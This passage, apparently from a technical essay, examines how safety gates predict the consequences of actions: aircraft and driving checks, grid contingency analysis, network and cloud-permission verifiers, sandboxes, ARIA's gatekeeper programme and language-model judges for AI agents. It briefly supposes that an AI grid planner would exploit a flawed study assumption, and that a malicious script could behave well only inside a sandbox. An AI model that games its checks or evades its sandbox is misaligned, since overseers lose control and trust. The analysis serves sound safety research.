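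The model therefore had to be accurate, and the developers could test it by flying. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported 141 hours of flight tests with about 1,600 automatic recoveries, the last of them over Death Valley and the canyons of the Sierra Nevada. Even if all 1,600 had succeeded, the failure rate could still have been as high as about 0.2 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence), and that bound applies only to conditions like those in the tests.

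The system entered service in 2014. AFRL's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September of that year. Lockheed Martin's page, also undated, puts the total at 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. One of those pilots was a student in Arizona who fainted during a high-speed manoeuvre and regained consciousness while the system was already rolling the aircraft upright. Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (May 2026) describes continuing work to expand and upgrade the system but gives no newer count.

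These counts are good evidence that the predictions are useful, because each save is a case where the pilot was about to crash. They don't give a success rate, since they leave out crashes the system failed to prevent and recoveries it started needlessly. AFRL estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of such crashes.

The prediction relies on a correct map, correct navigation and an aircraft that can still pull 5 g. It would not account for a new radio mast that is missing from the map. Some problems also appeared only in service. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the squadron that had tested the system was still testing fixes for them years after the first installations.

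### Checking the advice of ACAS X

ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system developed by the US Federal Aviation Administration, advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. It selects its advice from a very large precomputed table, which nobody can judge by reading.

In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jean-Baptiste Jeannin, Khalil Ghorbal and colleagues checked the system's advice against a separate model. They wrote equations for the motion of the two aircraft and worked out, for each advisory, the positions and speeds from which following it avoids a collision. They then used a theorem prover to prove that these safe regions are correct under stated assumptions.

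For example, suppose two aircraft are flying straight towards each other at the same height, closing at 200 metres a second. The advisory tells one pilot to climb at 1,500 feet a minute, or 7.6 metres a second. The pilot takes 5 seconds to react and then accelerates upwards at a quarter of g. A collision means coming within 150 metres horizontally and 30 metres vertically. If the aircraft are 5 kilometres apart when the advisory comes, the climbing one is more than 130 metres higher by the time they are within 150 metres horizontally, so the advisory is safe. If they are 2 kilometres apart, it is about 21 metres higher at that point, so the same advisory is unsafe.

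*Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026), a paper on reusing proofs when a model changes, restates the theorem in this form:

(init ∧ L⁻¹) → [((advisory; ?L⁻¹ ∪ skip); acc; motion)\*] nocol

L⁻¹ is the safe region for the current advisory, and "init" contains a few simple starting conditions. If both hold at the start, the aircraft do not collide ("nocol"), however the loop in the square brackets runs. On each pass, the system either issues a new advisory, which must pass the test L⁻¹, or keeps the old one ("skip"). The pilot then accelerates and both aircraft move. The star allows any number of passes. The proof covers any advisory that passes the test, regardless of where it came from.

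When Jeannin and colleagues compared an early version of ACAS X with their safe regions, they found cases where the system's advice conflicted with the theorem. These cases deserved attention but would not necessarily have led to a collision, because L⁻¹ requires an advisory to stay safe with no further advice, while the real system can tell the pilot a few seconds later to climb faster or to reverse. A check based on this region alone would therefore reject some advice that a later correction would have made safe.

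The theorem assumes that the other aircraft doesn't turn or change its climb rate unexpectedly. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) drops this assumption and treats the encounter as a game in which the other aircraft makes its own decisions. A shield treats its environment in much the same way.

A second assumption is that pilots follow the advice within the allowed time. It has failed in practice with TCAS, the older system that ACAS X is meant to replace. In July 2002, two aircraft were on a collision course near Überlingen, Germany. One crew received a TCAS instruction to climb but followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend. The other crew also descended, as TCAS had instructed. The aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board. TCAS had predicted the conflict correctly, and its advice would have separated the aircraft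 if both crews had followed it.

### A safe following distance

The best-known consequence check for self-driving cars is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, which makes driving systems, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They wanted an explicit mathematical standard that people could inspect and that any manufacturer's car could meet.

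Its central rule gives the gap a car must leave behind the car in front. The worst case is that the front car brakes as hard as it can, while the rear car keeps accelerating until it responds and then brakes only gently. If the rear car travels at *v* and the front car at *w*, the gap must be at least

*v*ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v* + *a*ρ)² / 2*b* − *w*² / 2*B*

Here ρ is the rear car's response time, *a* is its greatest acceleration during that time, *b* is the least braking it will apply afterwards and *B* is the hardest the front car can brake. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it responds, the third is its braking distance and the last is the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

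Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres a second, or 72 kilometres an hour. The response time is 0.5 seconds, and the rear car accelerates by at most 3 metres per second squared during it. It then brakes at 4 or more, and the front car brakes at 8 or less. The required gap is

10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25 ≈ 43 metres

At this speed, 43 metres is a little over two seconds of driving, close to what driving instructors recommend. If worn brakes reduce the rear car's deceleration to 2.5 metres per second squared, the third term rises to 92.5 and the required gap to about 78 metres. A car that still assumes 4 would apply the formula correctly, but to an outdated braking figure, and would keep a gap of only 43 metres. If the front car then made an emergency stop, the rear car would hit it at about 13 metres a second.

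A manufacturer could avoid this by assuming 2.5 for every car. But if each car is 5 metres long, a lane at this speed carries about 1,500 cars an hour with gaps of 43 metres, but only about 870 with gaps of 78 metres. Other drivers are also more likely to pull into longer gaps.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a machine-checked proof that cars following the rule don't collide lengthwise, and that the rule is optimal in that direction. It then turns the proved model into a Python program in steps that preserve the proof, and runs simulated cars with monitors that measure whether the simulation agrees with the model. If an unproved version fails a simulated test, the failure also applies to the formal model, so engineers can correct it there. These methods can't establish how often real drivers break the model's assumptions.

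The main criticism of RSS concerns drivers who break its rules. According to *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), a study of the rules in formal logic, there would be no accidents if all cars in traffic followed them. Many drivers won't follow them. Suppose a driver cuts in 15 metres ahead of a car that has kept the required 43-metre gap, and immediately brakes at 8 metres per second squared. If the rear car responds as slowly and brakes as gently as the model allows, it will hit the other car. RSS holds the driver who cut in responsible, but it does not prevent the crash.

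Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that no car can be absolutely safe, because a car surrounded by traffic cannot escape if another car swerves into it. They aim instead for a self-driving car that never causes an accident. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes their rules as breaking safety down into concrete conditions that people can check, linked by assumptions and guarantees.

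I find no flaw in the mathematics, but requiring that a car never be to blame for a collision is weaker than requiring that it never collide. A passenger who hears that a car is "provably safe" will probably expect the stronger guarantee.

### Simulating the loss of each component

Power grid operators check a plan by simulating possible failures. Their standard test is the *N-1 criterion*. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, which investigated a 2003 blackout, describes it as requiring the system to stay reliable even after losing a key generator or transmission facility.

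Suppose two identical power lines connect a city to a distant power station. Each can carry 1,000 megawatts, and the plan sends 600 through each. If one fails, all 1,200 megawatts shift to the other, which overheats. The plan fails the test, so the operator has to limit the total to 1,000 megawatts or find another source for the rest.

A real grid has many routes, and power divides among them according to their electrical properties. The physical laws are well known, so a computer can calculate the flow in every line and the voltage at every substation. It simulates removing one component, solves the equations again and checks the results against the limits, then repeats this for every other component. A grid with 5,000 components needs 5,000 cases. Testing every pair would need about 12.5 million, which is partly why operators usually test single failures and only selected combinations.

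Operators repeat the test during the day because the grid keeps changing. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the American power industry research institute EPRI, notes that control rooms typically run such tools every 5 or 10 minutes, or after an event.

### The blackout of August 2003

Each run starts from a state estimate, which a program assembles from measurements taken across the grid. On 14 August 2003, this program stopped working properly at MISO, which coordinated much of the grid in the American Midwest. About 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power that afternoon.

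The Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces the problem to missing data. A line in Indiana had gone out of service, but MISO's program had no automatic link to its status and treated it as working, so the calculated flows didn't match the measured ones. An analyst switched off the program's automatic runs to correct the line's status by hand, then forgot to switch them back on. By the time somebody noticed, a line in Ohio had also failed, and the program was missing its status too.

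EZ-pdh's *Systems Failure Anatomy of a Blackout*, a course text for engineers, dates the failure of MISO's estimator from 12:15 to 16:04. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three important lines failed in the area of FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company. FirstEnergy's alarm system had also broken down. According to *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report by NERC, the North American reliability organisation, FirstEnergy's operators received no new alarms after 14:14 and took more than 90 minutes to suspect a fault. Another line failed two minutes after MISO's estimator recovered, and the uncontrolled cascade began.

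The model of the grid's physics was good enough. When investigators later simulated conditions at 15:05 with complete data, the grid could have survived any of more than 800 single failures, including the loss of the first FirstEnergy line. But an N-1 result covers only the next failure, so the analysis must be rerun from the new state after each one, and that afternoon the automatic analysis wasn't working. A gate that relies on a state estimate should refuse new plans, or at least raise an alarm, when the estimate no longer matches the measurements.

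### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls it the most severe blackout in Europe for more than 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage. Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025), a trade-press summary of the panel's earlier factual report, says that regional centres had found no violations of the N-1 criterion in their planning studies.

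Voltage in a grid depends on *reactive power*, which moves back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. A power station that absorbs it lowers the voltage nearby. Lightly loaded lines produce it, so voltage tends to rise when less power flows through them.

Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, calculated each day how many conventional power stations it needed to control the voltage. According to its report *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), these calculations always assumed that every plant met its legal obligations, but conventional stations did not absorb the reactive power the rules required. Most renewable plants were subject to a simpler rule, which required them to absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. They broke this rule in about 22 per cent of cases.

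The operator also couldn't observe generators smaller than 1 megawatt, such as rooftop solar panels. Shortly after 12:22, these generators lost nearly 700 megawatts of output, which the control room could detect only as an unexplained rise in demand.

Operators' response to an earlier problem made this one worse. From 12:03, power and voltage had swung back and forth across the grid. Operators reduced exports and connected extra lines, which stopped the swings but raised the voltage. They also asked for another gas-fired station, but it needed an hour and a half to start so, like the slow valve on the water tank, it could help only if ordered early enough.

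At 12:32:57, a transformer in Granada disconnected wind and solar plants that were supplying 355 megawatts. Red Eléctrica says voltage on the main grid there was below 418 kilovolts, within the permitted limit of 435. The plants had been absorbing reactive power, so their loss pushed the voltage up to 424. More plants disconnected in Badajoz 19 seconds later, then in several other provinces, and each loss raised the voltage further. The whole system collapsed 27 seconds after the first disconnection.

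The automatic defences were designed mainly for a shortage of power, in which the frequency falls and disconnecting customers helps restore the balance. They disconnected customers as planned, but this also raises the voltage, so it spread the problem to the north of the country.

Red Eléctrica counts twelve failures in the blackout, from "N-1" to "N-12", and argues that no grid is built to withstand so many. The blackout was less of a coincidence than twelve independent failures would have been, because each disconnection made the next more likely and many plants shared the same weaknesses. A simulation that removed one plant and assumed that all the others would hold the voltage down couldn't reveal either problem.

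The parties still disagree about responsibility. Red Eléctrica blames power stations that broke the rules. EPRI's review, which the power companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for, notes that the number of stations scheduled to control voltage was the lowest of 2025. Strategic Energy Europe, citing the Spanish government's inquiry, reports that one of the ten scheduled units had dropped out the day before and nobody had replaced it. ENTSO-E's panel, which was not asked to assign liability, found several causes. It noted that some generators had not met the requirements, but also that the rules didn't specify how quickly conventional stations had to respond. Operators manually connected shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, and only about 58 per cent of the reactors' capacity was in use at 12:32.

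Better studies were possible, whoever was at fault. EPRI reports that voltages in Spain had repeatedly exceeded their limits, causing frequent disconnections, so measurements contradicted the assumption of full compliance. Engineers could have given each plant a range based on its past behavior. Enlit, a trade publication, reports that the panel now wants planning to allow for rapid rises in voltage.

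An AI system that plans the grid at the lowest cost would tend to exploit a mistaken assumption in the study. Stations that run only to control voltage cost extra, so the system would schedule as few as were allowed in the study.

### What makes a physical model credible

The systems differ in how much their models have to predict and in what they can do when a prediction is bad:

| | Auto GCAS | RSS following distance | N-1 analysis |
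|---|---|---|---|
| What the model predicts | The path of one aircraft | The gap between two cars | Flows and voltages across a grid |
| How far ahead | A few seconds | About 6 seconds | The state after a failure, for plans up to a day ahead |
| Safe state | Wings level and climbing | Stopped behind the other car | None that is simple to reach |
| Assumption most at risk | The map is complete | Other drivers stay within the limits | Every plant responds as the rules require |

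A model with few variables is easier to test because engineers can try most of the combinations that matter. The F-16 tests could cover many speeds, dive angles and landscapes, but no test programme could cover all the states of a national grid, which has thousands of plants with settings chosen by different owners.

Known physical laws make up for some of the missing tests. The law that gives a car's braking distance holds at a speed nobody has tried, whereas a neural network trained on recordings of slower cars may fail there. But engineers still have to measure the numbers that go into these laws, such as how hard a car with worn brakes can slow down. Long records help because they include rare conditions, but only if engineers use them. The Spanish records contained warnings that the daily studies left out.

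Short predictions limit the damage from errors in the model's numbers. If a model is wrong about an aircraft's acceleration by 1 metre per second squared, its predicted position is off by 8 metres after 4 seconds and by 1,800 metres after a minute. Short predictions are enough only if they end in a safe state, such as an F-16 climbing away from the ground. A power grid has no equivalent safe state, because switching it off is the harm operators are trying to prevent.

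These checks have failed when a crew followed a controller's instructions, when a line's status never reached a computer, and when power stations didn't do what the rules required. The laws of motion and electricity held in each case. How far a car travels while braking can be calculated from the laws of motion, but predicting whether its driver will brake takes a different kind of model, with much weaker evidence behind it.

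## Networks, cloud permissions and software

A computer is easier to predict than a driver because people wrote the rules it follows. A router forwards a message according to code and configuration that engineers can read or at least run. A computer's state is also easier to measure. The gauge on the water tank was accurate only to within 2 litres, but a program can read every bit of a file exactly. Unlike a motorway, a disk can also be copied, so engineers can try an action on the copy and then discard it.

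The code may still be too long for anyone to understand, and vendors often keep it secret. Checkers for computer systems therefore either calculate with a simplified model of the code or run the code itself where it can't do harm.

### Predicting where packets will go

Data crosses a network in small pieces called packets. Each router uses a forwarding table to determine where to send a packet next. Engineers usually write a configuration for each router rather than the table itself. The routers then exchange information about which addresses they can reach, and each router builds its table from that information. A one-line change to one router can therefore redirect traffic on the other side of the network.

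The tool Batfish predicts the effects of a configuration change before engineers make it. Brown, Fogel and colleagues (2023) describe the steps in *Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool*. Each vendor has its own configuration language, so Batfish first translates every router's configuration into a common form. It then simulates the routers exchanging routes until their tables stop changing. The simulation needs data on which links are working and which routes the neighbouring networks announce. It produces the forwarding tables that the network would have under the new configuration.

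The next step is to check those tables against a specification. Suppose router R1 has two equally good routes to some database servers, one direct and one through router R2. An engineer adds a filter to the direct link that allows only SSH, a protocol for remote login. Every line of the new configuration is valid. A test query to a database may well arrive, because R1 happened to send it through R2.

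Batfish instead starts with the set of all packets that could enter at R1 and follows it along both routes. The filter on the direct link lets through only the SSH packets, while the other route lets through the whole set. Batfish finds that database queries are dropped on the direct link but arrive by the other route, and it reports an example.

Batfish describes packet headers with 261 yes-or-no variables, which have more than 10⁷⁸ combinations, too many to list one by one. It instead stores each set of packets as a *binary decision diagram*, a decision tree compressed by merging identical branches. A set such as "all packets addressed to the database servers" then takes little memory, however many packets it contains.

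The largest network that Brown and colleagues tested had 2,735 devices and nearly 16 million routes. A laptop could read its configurations, work out the tables and answer 100 questions about reachability in about 5 minutes. The original version took hours, so engineers could not have run it before every change.

*A General Approach to Network Configuration Analysis*, the 2015 paper that introduced Batfish, reports that the tool found many violations in the networks of two large universities. The operators confirmed that most were configuration errors. Brown and colleagues describe a later case in which an engineer was changing how a network connected to its internet provider. The engineer expected to change two devices, but Batfish's predictions showed that this would not work. The correct change, found after several more attempts, involved ten devices.

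### How well the model matches real routers

Batfish models the routers' software instead of running it, and the model may be wrong. Brown and colleagues rarely found errors caused by small differences between software versions, though people often expect these. Most errors came from situations that the vendors' manuals don't cover. For example, a configuration may tell a router to filter a neighbour's routes with a rule called "customers-in" when nobody has defined a rule of that name. The manual doesn't specify whether the router will then accept every route or reject every route.

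The developers now look for such cases in advance. They build small laboratory networks with unusual configurations, run the vendors' real software on them and compare the results with Batfish's predictions. They repeat the comparison every day because changes to Batfish's code could introduce new errors. Users report few modelling errors, but the method can still miss some, because engineers can only test the configurations they think of.

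Brown and colleagues also found that a model with errors can still be useful, because it can find serious mistakes in a configuration. This is less reassuring for a gate than for a tool that only looks for mistakes, because a gate also has to be right when it finds none.

Engineers at Google had much worse results with Batfish. Krentsel, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Accessible Model-Free Verification*, tried it on 1,500 router configurations from their production network, and all of them failed at the first step because they used features that Batfish doesn't support. A gate should refuse any configuration it can't read, so a gate built on Batfish would have refused every one.

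A smaller experiment by Krentsel and colleagues showed an error that is harder to notice. They connected three routers in a chain and gave each port an address. In the configuration, the address came before the command that allows the port to have one. The real router software accepted this order, but Batfish ignored the address and predicted that the second router could not reach the first. This error would cause a false refusal here, but it could have led to a wrong approval if the specification had required the two routers to stay separated.

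The two papers draw on different evidence. Brown and colleagues rely partly on reports from users, and engineers whose networks Batfish can't read are unlikely to become users. Krentsel and colleagues tested one very large network and were proposing an alternative to Batfish. They also surveyed 30 network engineers, and of those who knew about such tools, 74 per cent named missing features among the biggest barriers to using them. The survey is small, but it suggests that Google's problem is common. Batfish's model appears to be good for networks whose features it covers, and engineers can check whether it covers their network's features before they rely on it.

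Writing the specification also proved difficult. "These computers should reach those servers" could mean that every computer must reach every server, or that each must reach at least one. Even a clear requirement can produce false alarms. If a computer should reach a server, Batfish may report a violation because the network drops packets with a forged sender address, as it should. Its developers made it ignore unlikely packets by default. This is sensible for an engineer looking for mistakes, but a gate that has to stop an attacker can't ignore forged addresses.

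The checker also needs the network's current configuration. Brown and colleagues report that in most networks, engineers commonly make changes outside the normal process. Many organisations therefore run Batfish regularly on the configurations in use. This finds errors that no earlier check caught, but only after they have reached the network.

### Running the routers' own software

Microsoft took a different approach with *CrystalNet*, which is designed to emulate large production networks faithfully (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2017). An emulator of this kind runs the vendors' own router software on ordinary computers and connects the copies as the real routers are connected. Nobody has to work out how a router handles an undefined rule, because the router's own software determines that. Liu and colleagues wanted to test network operations in advance because small problems, including bugs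 in the devices' software, can quickly cause large outages.

Emulation can also reveal problems between different vendors' routers. In Google's network, one vendor's routers sent an unusual but valid message that crashed the routing software on another vendor's routers and caused a partial outage. Batfish uses one general model of how routers behave, so it could not have predicted the crash.

An emulated network only shows what happens to the packets sent through it, so Krentsel and colleagues combined the two methods. They let the emulated routers build their forwarding tables, then gave those tables to Batfish, which checked every possible packet. A copy of a 30-router section of Google's network took 12 to 17 minutes to start, then about 3 minutes to settle after receiving its configurations and millions of recorded routes. In a separate test, they emulated 1,000 devices on a cluster of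 17 machines.

The emulator can't reproduce faults in the routers' specialised chips, because it replaces the chips with software. Some routing decisions also depend on which message arrives first, and a single run shows only one order. Krentsel and colleagues suggest running several copies in parallel, but the dangerous order may not occur in any of them. Each run also assumes a particular set of working links, so every failure or combination of failures needs its own run, as in the N-1 analysis of a power grid. A written model is better suited to this kind of search because it can represent many cases at once.

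### The Facebook outage of October 2021

On 4 October 2021, Facebook (now Meta) disconnected all its data centres from one another. Facebook (2021) explained that during routine maintenance, someone issued a command to assess the capacity of its backbone, the network that links the data centres, and the command took down every backbone connection. Facebook had a tool for auditing such commands and stopping mistakes, but a bug prevented it from stopping this one.

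The damage then spread to a part of the system that still worked. Facebook's name servers, which tell other computers where to find its websites, could not reach the data centres. According to Communications of the ACM, the servers then withdrew the announcements that told the rest of the internet how to reach them. This would be reasonable if one site lost its connection, because users could go to another. But every site had lost its connection, so users could not find Facebook at all. The outage lasted about six hours, and Richard (2022) reports in *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* that it also affected the internal tools Facebook's engineers used.

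Facebook has not published the command or the bug, so outsiders can't tell whether the tool predicted the command's effects wrongly, checked only its form, or correctly rejected it but failed to block it. Under any of these explanations, the fault was in the checking system, which is part of the trusted base. Most of the bugs in verified distributed systems were also outside the parts that the proofs covered.

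A second limit could have reduced the damage without predicting anything. For instance, a gate could limit each command to a tenth of the backbone routers at once, and wait for measurements before allowing the next tenth. This crude rule slows down safe maintenance, but it doesn't depend on the audit tool being right about the command, provided that the gate runs separately from the tool and can identify which routers a command will change.

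### Who could gain access

Cloud permissions can be modeled even more exactly. Customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing and storage, control access to their data with policies. A policy is a list of statements that each allow or deny certain users a certain action on certain files. A request succeeds if at least one statement allows it and none denies it.

Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, describe Zelkova, a tool that turns a policy into a logical formula. The formula is true for exactly the requests that the policy would grant. One of their examples, slightly simplified here, is a university course that keeps an exam and its answers in an online folder. The policy has two statements:

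- Everyone may read any file in the folder.
- Students may not read the answers.

Let *p* be the person making the request and *r* the file that the person wants to read. The policy grants the request if

(*r* is in the folder) ∧ ¬(*p* = student ∧ *r* = answers)

The staff want students to read only the exam, teaching assistants to read the exam and the answers, and nobody else to read anything. Their specification is

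(*p* = student ∧ *r* = exam) ∨ (*p* = assistant ∧ (*r* = exam ∨ *r* = answers))

The policy is safe if every request that makes the first formula true also makes the second one true. Zelkova checks this with an *SMT solver*, a program that looks for values that satisfy a formula or proves that there are none. Here it looks for a request that the policy grants and the specification forbids. It finds one where *p* is a stranger and *r* is the answers. Whoever wrote the policy was thinking about students and accidentally published the answers to everyone else. The policy also lets students read other files in the folder, such as a class list.

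Some AWS customers look for such mistakes with a form check that searches the policy's text for an asterisk, which stands for "everyone". Backes and colleagues show why this is unreliable with two policies for a message queue. Both use the asterisk to let everyone send messages, on condition that the messages come from a particular source. The first policy is secure, but the condition in the second has the prefix "ForAllValues", which makes it true when a request names no source. Anybody can therefore send messages to the second queue by leaving the source out.

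By 2018, Zelkova was answering between a few million and tens of millions of questions a day. In a sample of a million, it answered 99 per cent within 160 milliseconds. If it can't handle part of a policy or runs out of time, it returns "unknown", which a gate can treat as a refusal. According to AWS, customers can use a related service, IAM Access Analyzer, to check access to their stored files before they deploy a permissions change.

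Zelkova's model can be this exact because the policy language is small, with no loops or arithmetic, and because AWS designed both the language and the system that enforces it. The model doesn't have to account for undocumented routers or mechanical wear, but the guarantee still depends on Zelkova translating the language correctly.

Writing the specification still requires judgement. Many customers want to know whether a policy makes their data "public". *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies* (D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues, 2024) explains that Zelkova counts a policy as public if, among other conditions, it allows access from more than a certain number of internet addresses. If the limit were 1,000, a policy that admitted a block of 256 addresses would not count as public under this condition, even if the addresses belonged to a competitor. *Stratified Abstraction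 of Access Control Policies* describes how Access Analyzer avoids the need for a specification by summarising who has access, which leaves the customer to decide whether that access is acceptable.

*Stop Guessing and Start Proving*, a conference talk about a simplified version of Zelkova, argued that formal guarantees are probably unnecessary for access policies. That may be right for a small company with ten short policies that somebody can read, but it is less convincing for AWS, where a mistake in one policy in a million could still affect many customers.

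The formula covers who is allowed to read a file, but not what happens afterwards. Zelkova's analysis of the policy would still be correct if a teaching assistant who is allowed to read the answers sold them to a student. It would also be correct if a student stole the assistant's password, because the formula does not distinguish the assistant from anyone else who logs in to the assistant's account.

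An AI agent usually works with permissions its owner has given it. If Zelkova proves that those permissions don't include deleting the backup, the agent can't delete it through AWS, however it phrases its commands. But if the agent needs permission to delete some files to do its job, the proof can't establish whether it will delete the right ones. That requires a prediction about each deletion.

### Trying the action before it counts

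The most direct way to predict what a command will do is to run it where its effects can be discarded. Engineers did this long before language models. The simplest version is a *dry run*, a mode in many programs that lists the changes a command would make without making them. A dry run of the command to delete "old-drafts" could list the files in the owner's backup, and a checker could then refuse the command.

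The list a dry run produces can be wrong if the real deletion uses separate code, because one might follow links and the other might not. The disk can also change between the dry run and the deletion.

A *database transaction*, a group of changes that a database either keeps or discards as a whole, avoids both problems. Suppose a company asks an agent to delete the records of customers who have not ordered anything for five years, which should be about 300 people. The agent makes a mistake with the dates, and its command deletes 48,000 records. If the command runs inside a transaction, a checker can count the deleted records and look for customers with unpaid bills before anyone else sees the change. The checker then has the database discard the transaction, which restores all 48,000 records.

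The command ran on the real data with the real database software, so nobody had to write a model of either. If the checker had approved the transaction, the database would have kept the changes the checker had inspected instead of running the command again, which is a considerable advantage over a dry run.

For commands that affect more than a database, engineers can use a *sandbox*, an isolated copy of a computer or part of one. They run the command in the copy and compare its files before and after. If the copy is separate, the command then has to run again on the real machine. A malicious script could detect which machine it was on, for example from the computer's name, and do harm only on the real one. Zhong and colleagues' staging filesystem for coding agents avoids the second run by keeping the changes the user inspected, as a database transaction does.

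Zhong and colleagues' system relies on the agent and the user to judge the waiting changes, and they may overlook something in a long list. A designer could add a written specification, such as a rule that at least one intact copy of every file must remain, and have a program test the changes against it. The program would compare real files with the rule, which is much easier than predicting what an arbitrary script will do to them.

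All these methods become unreliable when an action has effects outside the copy. Suppose a command in the sandbox asks a bank to make a payment. If the request reaches the bank, the money moves during the test. If the request is blocked, engineers have to write a stand-in that replies in the bank's place. The stand-in is a world model of the bank and can make wrong predictions like any other. It might accept a payment that the real bank would reject, which would change the command's later steps. Discarding a database transaction also doesn't recall an email that the command sent while it was running.

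Timing causes errors even within one system. Suppose a checker confirms that none of the customers to be deleted has an open order, but at the same moment another program adds an order for one of them. A database with strict settings will reject one of the two changes, but many databases default to looser settings for speed and may keep both. Testing the deletion on a copy of the system with no other users would never reveal this problem. Running a copy for an hour also won't reveal what a script will do at midnight, unless somebody moves the copy's clock forward.

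The largest gap in what a sandbox can predict is how people will react. Suppose an agent drafts an email telling 40,000 customers that their accounts will close on Friday. A sandbox can show the exact text and the list of recipients, but not how many customers will move their money to another company. Even a perfect copy of every computer involved would not help, because the harm depends on what people do after reading the email.

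Designers can deal with some of this by having the sandbox hold anything that would leave the system, such as emails and payment requests, in a queue. The rest of the command can finish, and the queue then goes to a person or a different checker. Changes to files then need only the exact check, and the uncertain predictions are limited to the few actions that affect the outside world. This works less well if the command needs an answer before it can continue, such as whether a payment succeeded.

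### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has spent more than two years on Safeguarded AI, a programme relevant to which domains suit this kind of check. The programme began in 2024 with a plan for a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would help to ensure that other AI systems acted only within mathematical safety guarantees. ARIA planned to show that the approach worked in areas where safety matters, and so persuade governments and companies that powerful AI should be used only through such gatekeepers.

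ARIA's web page *Safeguarded AI* describes how the programme divided its work. Some teams would develop the mathematics and software for world models, specifications and proofs. A non-profit organisation would receive £18 million to develop the machine learning. Other teams would apply the gatekeeper to problems such as running energy networks, planning clinical trials and managing telecommunications.

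In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part. David Dalrymple, who then directed the programme and was a lead author of "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI", explained why in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that ordinary AI development would soon produce many of the abilities the £18 million was meant to pay for, and that the selection would more likely than not have ended without a winner. The programme would instead expand its mathematical tools, which future AI models could use. ARIA said its conviction in the programme's vision was unchanged.

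Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall, a program that filters network traffic, to protect connections between parts of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. He said he turned to software because he expected AI to change society sooner, so the programme had to produce useful results sooner, and feedback is much faster in information technology. He also wanted tools that would help people oversee AI systems as those systems took on longer research tasks.

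The programme published a new thesis in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann, the programme's new director, repeats that AI progressed faster than expected and adds that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to come in time. The programme would therefore concentrate on making society more resilient. The £18 million went to the tools.

Its first area of application is cybersecurity. Ammann argues that the need is urgent because AI is getting better at attacking computers. Ammann cites a programme run by DARPA, the American military research agency, as an example of what verification can do. Verified software components in that programme withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. The proofs took a lot of work, which grew quickly with the size of the software, but Ammann expects AI to reduce it.

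ARIA says it stopped funding one component because it expected to get it without paying, and changed how it sought influence because the politics had changed. None of its stated reasons was that someone had built a world model of a power grid or a clinical trial and found it inadequate. A funder has an interest in presenting a change of plan as a response to success elsewhere, but these explanations fit what the programme did, since it kept the work on world models and put more money into it.

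The choice of cybersecurity is weak evidence that software is the easier place to start. An advantage of exact, copyable systems is that engineers can test a prediction in minutes. The new goal is also narrower than the old one. A proof that a firewall blocks every forbidden packet concerns the firewall's output, whereas a gatekeeper for an energy network would have to predict how each proposed action would affect the grid. Success with the firewall would show that AI can reduce the work of producing proofs, but not that anyone can model the grid well enough.

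The programme still has the broader aim. Ammann lists energy, transport, supply chains and medical devices as later applications, and describes systems with a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, much like the Simplex architecture. The programme is due to end in late 2027, so it may not reach most of these applications. For scientific models of subjects such as epidemics, ecosystems and economies, Ammann suggests in the thesis that verification may have to aim for a lower target, consistency instead of correctness.

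## Language models as predictors of what an agent's action will do

Engineers can copy a database or a filesystem, but not an airline's website or a banking app. Agents that work by clicking and typing on a screen spend much of their time in programs like these, and nobody has written a model of most of them. Several research groups therefore use a language model as the world model. Before the agent acts, this second model takes a description of the screen and the proposed action, predicts what will happen, and judges whether the result breaks a rule.

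A language model can make a prediction about almost any program, because its training data include manuals, source code and user complaints. No hand-written model covers as many programs. But a check that relies on a language model lacks the formal guarantee that a hand-written model can provide.

### A check made of text

In the simplest design, every part of the check is text. The state estimate lists the buttons, menus and words on the screen, the prediction is a short paragraph, and the safety specification is a set of policies in ordinary English. A trained model then decides whether the prediction conflicts with the policies. In the water tank example, the verifier could calculate the highest level the world model allowed and compare it with 100 litres. Here it can't calculate a worst case, because a paragraph doesn't define a set of possible states.

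Suppose an agent proposes to delete "old-drafts", the folder that might be a link to the only backup. A language model might predict that the folder will disappear and free some space. That prediction is usually right, but it gives the judge no reason to refuse on the one machine where the deletion destroys the backup. A more capable model might advise the agent to check for a link first, but this isn't guaranteed.

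A language model used to predict the effects of an agent's actions belongs at Level 1 of Dalrymple and colleagues' ranking of world models, with other trained simulators that nobody can inspect. Confidence in it has to come from experiments.

### Changing the system's Python version

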